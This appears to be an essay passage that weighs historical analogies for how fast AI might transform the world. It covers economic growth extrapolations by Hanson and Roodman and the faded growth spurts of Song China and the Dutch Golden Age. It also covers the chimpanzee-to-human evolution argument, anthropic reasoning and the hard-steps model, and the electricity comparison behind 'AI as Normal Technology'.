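The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings may each have taken thousands of years. Much of the speed-up came with the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Some people who expect AI to transform the world treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent and argue that growth could speed up that much again.

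This argument concerns the whole economy, so it does not depend on who wins a race. It also looks more rigorous than most analogies, because economists have fitted equations to long series of estimates and extended the curves into the future. The two best-known attempts are by Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, and David Roodman, who worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

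### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of economic history into a few long periods, or modes. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a faster kind of growth takes over. The version he preferred has three:

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over what came before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
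| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The first speed-up comes from comparing hunting with the evolution of animals, whose largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson acknowledged that brain size isn't directly comparable to economic output. Without this comparison, only two speed-ups remain.

He then assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. If it matched the step from farming to industry, the new doubling time would be

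$$\frac{6.3 \text{ years}}{144} = 0.044 \text{ years} \approx 2.3 \text{ weeks}$$

The other two ratios give 1.3 and 2.1 weeks. Hanson thought that if the pattern held, the change would probably come within a century.

The three answers are close together, but they all depend on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which requires growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson explained that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition to the industrial mode, which his model dated to 2020, but growth is still only about 3% a year. When he wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. Using that figure, industry is only 61 times as fast as farming, and another step of the same size gives a doubling time of three months.

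Hanson also fitted a version with four modes, which matched the data almost as well and put the next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years in June 1998, while the abstract of his final version gives a doubling time of days. Between the two, he changed only how he modelled the history.

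### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did without separate modes. In the simplest form of his model, growth depends on the size of the economy, *Y*:

$$\text{growth rate} = sY^B$$

The economy grows at a steady rate *s* if *B* is zero, but growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger if *B* is above zero. The usual explanation for the speedup is that a larger economy supports more people who have ideas, and everyone can use a good idea at the same time. The ideas raise output, which supports even more people and ideas.

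Roodman's preferred estimate of *B*, from data going back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 19 years, as the last one before 2019 did, the later ones take

$$13 + 8.9 + 6.1 + 4.1 + \dots \approx 41 \text{ years}$$

Output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks, has a median date of 2047. That date is earlier because the model's growth rate for an economy of today's size is higher than the actual rate.

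Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite. He suggests it could still increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. In one simulation he let production use up natural resources, and output fell to zero just as the explosion was beginning. He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Roodman also tried starting the model a million years ago. It then gave humanity a 98% chance of never reaching explosive growth, and only one of 99 simulated histories reached it. When he started the model in 10,000 BCE, an eventual explosion was almost certain. Roodman offered two explanations for the million-year result. The model may be roughly right and humanity was lucky, which would be an observation selection effect, since nobody in the unlucky histories would be around to notice. Or the model may leave out something important, which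 he thought it surely did.

People still use this history to argue about AI. In July 2025, *The Economist* opened a briefing on explosive growth by noting that world growth rose from 0.1% a year before 1700 to 2.8% in the twentieth century. Roodman posted his paper to a public research archive in May 2026, with the median still at 2047.

Others rely more on the mechanism than on the curve. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives an even chance of 30% annual growth by 2043. But he found it more plausible that ideas get harder to find, so growth speeds up only while extra output leads to extra people. That stopped when richer societies began having fewer children, which would explain why growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady since about 1880. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive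 economic growth*, a report for the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson argues that AI could restart the process, because extra output would pay for more machines that do people's work, and these would produce more output.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts depend on a small difference in one assumption. Growth eventually slows if doubling all the machines, including the AIs, slightly less than doubles output, but accelerates toward infinity if it slightly more than doubles output. Roodman makes nearly the opposite complaint about standard economics, which he says produces steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model.

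### Curves whose dates have passed

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early curve of this kind by the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, based on the rate at which coal use was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

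The date comes from a 1909 essay in which each phase of history lasts the square root of the length of the previous one. If the mechanical age ran for 400 years from 1600, the electrical age would last 20 years and the next phase about four and a half, so thought would reach its limit in 2025. If the mechanical age ended in 1900 instead, the limit would come in 1921. The rule gives these dates only if time is measured in years. If the same 400 years are counted as 4,800 months, the electrical age lasts 69 months, or less than six years.

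Coal power also grew more slowly than Adams's law predicted. Adams estimated that the power people got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840. At that pace, it would now be several thousand times what it was in 1900. But the world mines only a little over ten times as much coal as it did then, and better engines can't make up the difference.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Birth rates started falling soon after they published it, and the world's population on that date was a little over eight billion.

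| Curve | Date at which it becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | 1921 or 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | November 2026 |
| A curve that Hanson fitted for comparison, 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman's model, using data up to 2000 | 2031 (median) |
| Roodman's model, using data up to 2019 | 2047 (median) |

Adding nineteen years of data made Roodman's date sixteen years later, because growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts. The date also depends on whose estimates of early output are used. With another economist's estimates, the data up to 2000 give a median date of 2022.

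Judging long extrapolations only by these misses would be unfair. Hanson found that, from data ending in 1900, his four-mode model would have predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The three-mode model, which he preferred, would have predicted only 22-fold growth.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the early data

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether anyone knows enough about early growth to fit such curves. He compared two accounts. In one, growth has risen with the size of the economy since farming began. In the other, it jumped once, over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He found almost no evidence that the jump continued an older trend.

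Much of the evidence for that trend comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who compiled population estimates going back a million years. Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman uses the same book for his population estimates but gives ancient figures less weight. He also tested what would happen if they were all too high or too low, and his median moved only to 2050 or 2043. But this test shifted the early figures in the same direction, while the dispute is about how fast they rose from one date to the next.

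Paul Christiano, who expects gradual change in AI, replied at length in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He largely accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are unreliable, and his arithmetic shows how much the case for accelerating growth depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a believable factor of about 100, and the figures are no longer evidence of a speed-up.

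Christiano still preferred the accelerating curve. A model with separate modes has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better, but he thought it fitted the period after 1500 terribly. He also pointed out that the centuries with unreliable data had supplied some of the best evidence against continuous acceleration, so discarding them weakens both sides' arguments.

Garfinkel answered that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are also partly guesswork and that a one-off transition could easily take a few hundred years. He thought farming and industrial societies differ too deeply for one equation to cover both, and listed seven differences, from their sources of energy to their attitudes towards commerce. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because all seven would have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel suggested that some of them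 had caused others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it worth inventing machines to save labour.

In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of 1, although any *B* above zero eventually leads to an explosion. Garfinkel had also estimated the exponent from population data up to 1700, at about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean steady growth, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. The early data therefore hardly distinguish between the two accounts.

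Roodman agreed that growth may speed up in separate episodes, but noted that Hanson had started from such episodes and still predicted another acceleration. Holden Karnofsky similarly writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that if the modern era began with a new mode of growth, a still faster one might follow. Garfinkel ended up thinking the two accounts were about equally plausible. Christiano summed up the historical evidence on whether growth will accelerate again as "maybe, maybe not".

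### The spurts that faded

Garfinkel and his critics mainly argued about accelerations that lasted, but many others did not last. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone disputes the idea that economies outside the modern West grew slowly or not at all between crises. He uses "efflorescence" for a spurt in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advance for a sustained period. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China, whose population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century.

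China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is perhaps the most striking case. It had paper money, printed books and huge cities. Its ironworkers widely used coke, a fuel made from coal, about seven hundred years before Abraham Darby adopted it in England. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, although later scholars have questioned the figure. Invaders took the north in 1127, and the Mongols later conquered the rest.

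*Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2025) gives better numbers for the Dutch case. It estimates productivity, meaning output after allowing for the labour, capital and education that went into it. Dutch productivity rose by 0.64% a year between 1540 and 1620, or by about two-thirds in total. British productivity never grew that fast in the eighteenth or nineteenth century. Between 1831 and 1873, when British output was growing fastest, productivity rose by only 0.35% a year. But Dutch productivity fell sharply between 1620 and 1665 and barely grew afterwards, so it had no upward trend from 1540 to 1800 as a whole.

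An observer in Amsterdam in 1620 could have pointed to eighty years of rising productivity and wrongly expected more. That error would not show up in Hanson's model or Roodman's, because the Dutch were far less than 1% of the world's population. The Song boom disappears for a different reason. Roodman's figures for world income per head have fixed points at the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Almost all of the Song boom, along with its end, falls between 1000 and 1500. His estimates even fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although Europeans are thought to have become richer after the Black Death.

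Hanson noticed that his curve missed the data mainly because he had not modelled fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. He wrote that his approach treats "only a handful" of the thousands of large changes in economic history as fundamental. That is reasonable for describing the long-run path of the world economy, but judging whether a new spurt will last requires counting the other changes too.

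### Growing faster or shrinking less

The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis found that economies became rich mainly by shrinking less often and less severely. They split each country's history into years when income per head rose and years when it fell. Average growth is then

$$g = f_{+}\,g_{+} + f_{-}\,g_{-}$$

where *f* is the share of years of each kind and *g* is the average change in those years. VoxEU's *Growing, shrinking and long run economic performance*, a summary of their research, gives these figures for 18 countries in Europe, North America and Australasia:

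| | 1820–1870 | 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which income per head fell | 34% | 12% |
| Average fall in those years | 3.04% | 1.23% |
| Average rise in the other years | 3.88% | 3.06% |
| Average change over all years | +1.40% | +2.55% |

In good years, these countries grew more slowly after 1950 than in the nineteenth century. Their long-run growth still nearly doubled, because bad years became much rarer and milder. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79% of the improvement to less shrinking and 21% to more growing.

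They found the same pattern in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century, average growth in good years fell from 2.85% to 2.47%, but the average loss in bad years fell further, from 2.78% to 1.98%. Overall growth in income per head rose from 0.15% to 0.43% a year. Britain had not had more long runs of growth than its rivals. Italy had more between 1348 and 1870, but also more long runs of decline, which repeatedly cancelled its gains.

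If this is right, the Industrial Revolution is a poor example of an economy suddenly growing faster than ever. Earlier economies could grow just as fast in good years, and Britain's main achievement was to keep what it gained. It would also mean nobody could have recognised the Industrial Revolution from a few decades of good growth. Broadberry and Wallis doubt that new technology explains much of the change, and give more weight to political stability and to laws that apply equally to everyone.

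The finding concerns income per head, while Hanson and Roodman model total output, which also rises with population. Growth in Britain's total output did speed up, from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 2.4% in 1831–1873. The annual figures are also uncertain. *Growing, Shrinking and Long Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2017), an earlier version of the research, put British growth in good years between 1700 and 1750 at 4.76%, not 2.85%. Both versions support the same conclusion, but the estimate changed this much even though few countries have better records for the period than Britain.

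### How often a spurt has lasted

Counting the growth spurts that faded greatly changes the base rate. The last row below adds four more that historians have proposed, in classical Greece, the early Roman Empire, Abbasid Iraq and Renaissance Italy.

| Which accelerations count | How many lasted |
|---|---|
| The shifts to farming and to industry | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Those two, plus Song China, medieval Europe, the Dutch Golden Age and Qing China | 2 of 6 (33%) |
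| The same list without farming | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The same list without farming, plus the four further cases | 1 of 9 (11%) |

These percentages are very rough. Even if the five cases in the third row were independent, one success would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%. They were not independent, because Britain borrowed farming methods and financial techniques from the Dutch. Treating the Dutch Golden Age as the first stage of the growth that Britain later sustained would give two successes in five.

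The list is also biased towards failure. Goldstone collected efflorescences as a contrast to modern growth, so he excluded lasting successes. But the list omits spurts in societies that left few records. For most of the world, usable data do not go back far enough for a fair count.

The growth spurts that faded are much better evidence about whether fast growth lasts than about how fast growth could become, since none came close to the 30% a year that Davidson considers. Ten years at that rate would multiply output almost fourteenfold, which would transform the world even if growth then stopped.

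### Rostow's take-off

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economist W. W. Rostow proposed a rule for recognising lasting growth as it began. He argued that an industrialising country goes through a "take-off" lasting two or three decades, after which growth becomes more or less automatic. During take-off, investment rises from about 5% of national income to over 10%, and one or more manufacturing industries grow quickly.

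Rostow dated the take-offs of nine countries, beginning with Britain in 1783–1802 and ending with Russia and Canada in 1914. He picked all nine knowing that they had industrialised, which is selection on the outcome. He also listed four take-offs that were still in progress, and these are a better test:

- **Argentina, from 1935.** Growth did not become automatic. Income per head was about a fifth lower in 1990 than in the mid-1970s.
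- **Turkey, from 1937.** The economy grew a good deal, but with repeated crises.
- **India, from 1952.** Income per head grew slowly for about three decades before speeding up.
- **China, from 1952.** The famine of 1959–1961 killed tens of millions of people, and rapid, lasting growth began only after the reforms of 1978.

Rostow had warned that it was too early to judge India and China. Both eventually grew fast, so a generous reader could count them as late successes, but neither followed his timetable. The nine older cases had problems too. The economist Simon Kuznets checked the available statistics and found that investment had generally not doubled during the periods Rostow named.

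Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik later looked for accelerations without assuming that they would last, and in *Growth Accelerations* they reported more than 80 since the 1950s. Those that lasted tended to follow economic reform, while those that followed external shocks tended to fade. Most were very hard to predict. They counted an acceleration only if fast growth continued for at least eight years, so even this list leaves out the shortest spurts.

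## The evolution of human intelligence, and the species that did not take over

Hanson began his series of growth modes with hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution. Yudkowsky puts more weight on the last six million, in which one line of apes pulled far ahead of every other animal. Chimpanzees and humans had a common ancestor at the start of that period. Their brains still have the same main parts, though a human brain is three or four times as large. People who expect a fast takeoff often reason from this in four steps:

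1. The human brain differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's.
2. Evolution produced the difference quickly by its own standards.
3. The difference gave humans control of the planet.
4. AI development resembles evolution closely enough that a modest improvement could have a similar effect.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans dominate the planet. Most of the disagreement is about whether building AI is like evolving an ape.

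Some people also use this history to argue that human-level AI is possible to build. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it too. This argument is about how hard AI is to build, while the comparison with chimpanzees is about how fast it would improve. Either could be right without the other, since AI might take centuries to build and then improve within days, or arrive soon and improve slowly.

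### What evolution was selecting for

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used human evolution to argue against the idea that each gain in intelligence is far harder to achieve than the one before. If that were true, evolution should have slowed down. By his figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. He admitted that named fossils are arbitrary markers, but brain size also seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period.

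A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better "software" had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking with less tissue, their brains should have shrunk. They grew about fourfold, so the extra thinking must have been worth the extra energy. Yudkowsky concluded that large gains in intelligence do not require exponentially more hardware. An AI could also use each gain to make the next one, which no ape could do, so he expected its progress to be much steeper.

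He had acknowledged in a 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, that he was arguing from "a sample size of one" and from a process very different from human thought.

In his 2018 essay, Christiano replied that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for inventing things, doing science or passing on knowledge. It favours individuals that leave more descendants, and a chimpanzee gains little by teaching others. Abilities can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. Cotra later made a similar point about aircraft features that hardly anyone was trying to improve. AI companies do select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

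Discussing this with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at general ability. But he still thought the human case was evidence of what is possible. Selection for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also design nuclear reactors. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must make a huge range of skills possible. He saw no reason why AI developers could not stumble on something similar.

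In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. He pointed out that researchers had neglected neural networks for years after a critical book about them, so they could overlook something important again.

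He also described how culture might take off abruptly even if natural selection had not neglected it. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − *p*) learners before somebody gets it wrong. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles that number from 10 to 20. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow gradually.

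Another reader multiplied Ngo's two estimates to get a 15% chance that Christiano was right on both points, and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further layer of argument had left him less sure he was asking the right questions. Others thought he had the first question backwards, because a believer in fast takeoff would predict that simple changes can have large effects.

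Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with a hypothetical example. Someone who studies physics for years and then turns to abstract algebra will learn it unusually fast. Their ability in algebra jumps suddenly, but only because they had been working on something else before. Ngo proposed a thought experiment to separate the two views, in which people breed monkeys for signs of progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than that of human ancestors, while Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

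In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison for a different reason. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and only genetic changes carried over. Culture removed this limit for humans. Developers already keep what a model has learned when they train it further, so AI has no equivalent limit to remove.

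Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013. The objection was that if most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold once, by learning to share knowledge, then AI cannot gain as much by crossing it again. He answered that humans may be only just over the threshold. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, but AIs could. He also gave the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing, a change that human history does not include.

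### The lineages that stayed behind

Humans are also one winner among many lineages with large or capable brains. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses several of the animals below.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory and tool use can evolve from a tiny worm-like animal | Whether such a brain could be extended to human level |
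| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Toolmaking does not require a large brain | Whether anything like science could follow |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | A brain about three times as heavy as a human's is not enough | Whether the obstacle was in the brain or the body |
| Whales and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | Large brains and learned calls can last for millions of years without technology | What they might have done with hands and fire |
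| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | A brain with nearly the same layout may have little effect on the world | How small the missing change was |
| Neanderthals | Over half a million years ago | Fire, tools and a brain at least as large as ours do not guarantee survival | Whether they would have built cities if left alone |

These animals are good evidence against the idea that a larger brain reliably leads to dominance. Dolphins' ancestors had unusually large brains for their bodies about 15 million years ago, but nothing comparable to human history followed. Even *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed. But Yudkowsky claims that some modest changes have enormous effects, and examples of changes that had no such effect can't refute that.

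Counting them as failures would also be misleading. The table and the human lineage together give a success rate of one in seven, but the first species to develop technology may prevent any other from doing so. Suppose ten lineages are evolving toward technology, and the first to develop it takes over the habitat of the rest. An observer will count one success in ten even if all ten would eventually have succeeded.

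Shulman and Bostrom call this preemption, and attribute the extinction of all other hominins to humans. Mills, Macalady and colleagues are more cautious in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives before humans "pulled up the ladder", but note that researchers still dispute whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Some Neanderthals had children with *Homo sapiens*, and most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

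Several hominin species were close behind humans but died out, which affects the speed argument too. Yudkowsky thought that if evolution had faced steeply diminishing returns, other species should have been close behind humans, just as many animals have rather similar poisons and none has a monopoly. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because every species in between is extinct. Fossils fill much of that gap. Chimpanzees have brains of about 400 cubic centimetres, *Australopithecus* had about 450, early *Homo erectus* about 850, and people today average about 1,350. On this measure the change was gradual, although what humans did with their larger brains eventually changed abruptly.

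### Why our own existence says little about the odds

Leaving out extinct relatives is a familiar kind of survivorship bias, and fossils can partly correct it. The other selection problem is harder to correct, because any species able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whatever the odds.

Shulman and Bostrom's paper examines this problem in the argument that AI must be feasible because evolution produced intelligence. They distinguished two versions of the argument. One infers that the design problem is not too difficult for human engineers. The other proposes to rerun evolution on fast computers. They estimated that simulating a billion years of all the world's nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Skipping the wasteful parts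 of evolution would help, but they could not say whether it would reduce the computation required by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. If it succeeded on only one planet in a huge number, engineers might have to simulate that many planets to repeat it, and designing intelligence could be far harder than it looks from Earth.

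A worked example shows why Earth's history does not settle this. Suppose there are two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first. On the easy one, humanlike intelligence evolves on half of all planets with life. On the hard one, it evolves on one in a million. A person who treats Earth as a planet picked at random from all those with life would calculate

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.000001} = 99.9998\%$$

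for the easy hypothesis. But nobody picked Earth at random. It had to be a planet with somebody on it, and there are two main rules for taking this into account.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class. Suppose that class is "evolved intelligent beings". Under either hypothesis, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, so observing that it evolved on Earth leaves the probability of the easy hypothesis at 50%.

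Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the easy hypothesis is true, 500,000 times as many planets have observers like us, so its probability goes back up to 99.9998%.

The 50% answer also requires a large universe. If only 1,000 planets had life, the hard hypothesis would imply about a 99.9% chance that no intelligent life evolved anywhere. The existence of any intelligent life would then strongly favour the easy hypothesis, even under the self-sampling assumption.

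Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two rules with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, with all the people in the reference class, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone in the heads world is in one of those rooms but only 1% of people in the tails world are. Under self-indication, you should start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then cancels this and leaves the odds even.

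Philosophers have not agreed on which rule to use, and each rule has awkward results. Self-indication can overwhelm almost any evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of the hard hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, someone using self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis was false. Self-sampling gives the evidence more weight, but its results depend on who belongs in the reference class. AI forecasters have the same difficulty when they choose a reference class of inventions or wars.

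The self-indication assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence either. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few observers would live on a planet as old as Earth. If it were very common, aliens might have arrived before humans evolved.

### What other clever animals add

Observers are certain to find that every step needed to produce them happened once in their own ancestry, but not that those steps also happened elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom argue that convergent evolution, in which similar traits arise independently in different lineages, partly escapes the selection effect.

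Humans did not need octopuses or crows to evolve, so these animals are closer to a fair sample. Suppose that clever animals outside the observers' own ancestry appear on 90% of inhabited planets if the early stages of intelligence are easy, and on 5% if they are hard. If the probability that those stages are easy starts at 50%, seeing such animals on Earth raises it to about 95%. The 90% and 5% figures are invented, but the calculation works under the self-sampling assumption, where human existence alone did not change the probability.

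Evidence from these animals only partly escapes the selection bias. An octopus may solve problems in a way that cannot be extended, much as making a chess program better at chess cannot turn it into a scientist. All these animals also inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and the evolution of nerve cells may have been extraordinarily lucky. The ancestor might also have had some less visible advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them rely on a family of proteins that the lineages' common ancestor already had.

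No other living species has closed the gap in intelligence between crows or elephants and humans. Shulman's slides on this problem list three explanations that remain open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the last step from animals like crows and elephants to humans may be very hard, or observers may exist only where the first brains happened to be easy to extend.

### The hard-steps model

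In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life. He saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time, humans should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it usually takes much longer, and that Earth was one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved in time. If so, the delay must have come from a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable.

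Hanson explained the consequences with locks. In his example, people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would take 10 or 100 hours on average. Among the people who succeed, a 100-hour lock takes about as long as a 10-hour one, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. They open the hard locks at roughly even intervals through the hour, with a similar gap left at the end.

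That final gap limits the number of hard steps. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Suppose that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and that humans appeared after 4.4 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early is

$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^7 = 21\%$$

With 20 steps the probability is about 1%, which rules out hundreds of steps. Carter at first allowed only one or two steps, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. Later estimates cut this to between one and two billion years, and he raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

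Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These came about 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.92 billion years expected for five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years. However, the main evidence that each step was improbable is that it apparently happened only once.

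Survivorship bias could make an evolutionary step look rarer than it was, because we miss the lineages that took it and then died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic compartments about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would have recognised them as a second case. The bias works the other way in the examples from war and invention, where missing failures make success look too common.

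The first occurrence of an evolutionary step could also prevent a second. The earliest life led to organisms that filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Mills and colleagues think oxygen could also explain why humans appeared so late. Complex animals could not evolve until the atmosphere could support them, so the delay may not have required any improbable step. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

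If they are right, AI looks easier to build, since engineers do not have to wait for a suitable atmosphere. Even if Carter is right, a step that was hard for evolution may be easy for people. For example, people easily make freely rotating wheels, which natural selection has hardly ever produced. Yudkowsky imagined a hidden obstacle that cut the number of planets with mice by a factor of 10⁵⁰, and thought an engineer might still overcome it easily, if necessary by studying mice.

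### When hidden luck would affect speed

Most of these results concern how hard AI is to build. They affect the speed of takeoff only if the luck came late, between apes and humans. Shah mentioned, but set aside, the possibility that culture needed fifty mutations at once and one ape happened to have them all. Observers would exist only where this had happened, and they would mistake a very improbable leap for a small, easy change. The comparison with chimpanzees would then be poor evidence that AI developers will find a similar shortcut.

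Under the hard-steps model, a series of such leaps is very unlikely. If there were five hard steps and the last produced humans, the chance that another also fell within the previous six million years is about half a percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow for at most one in that period. Yudkowsky argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to contain any. His conclusion follows if the final step could begin only from an ape like *Australopithecus*, because hard steps should normally take hundreds of millions of years even on lucky planets. But if the final step could have begun from many kinds of clever animal, it had much more time in which to occur and could still have been hard.

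Yudkowsky tried to work out what a hidden hard step would look like to AI developers. Many systems would improve themselves for a while and then get stuck at about the same level, somewhere below a mouse. The first to get past that point might then improve very quickly, since the rest had been easy for evolution. He had little confidence in this as practical advice. It is also hard to tell when a program has reached the level of a mouse, since he noted that software could already find large prime numbers but could not eat cheese.

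## Electricity, false alarms and AI winters as arguments for gradual change

People who expect gradual change also choose their cases selectively. They often cite electricity, which took decades to transform factories. Some people cite old panics about trains and printing presses to argue that fears of AI are exaggerated. Others cite the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI research collapsed, to argue that the current boom will fade too.

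The best-known version of the electricity argument is in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay from Second Thoughts, describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations and laws change to suit them. An AI that improved its own design would speed up the first stage, but Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the delay comes later.

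### How factories adopted electric power

The argument draws on economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers while productivity hardly rose. David answered that electricity had gone through a similar delay. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, repeats his figures. The light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Narayanan used factory electrification as his main comparison in a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

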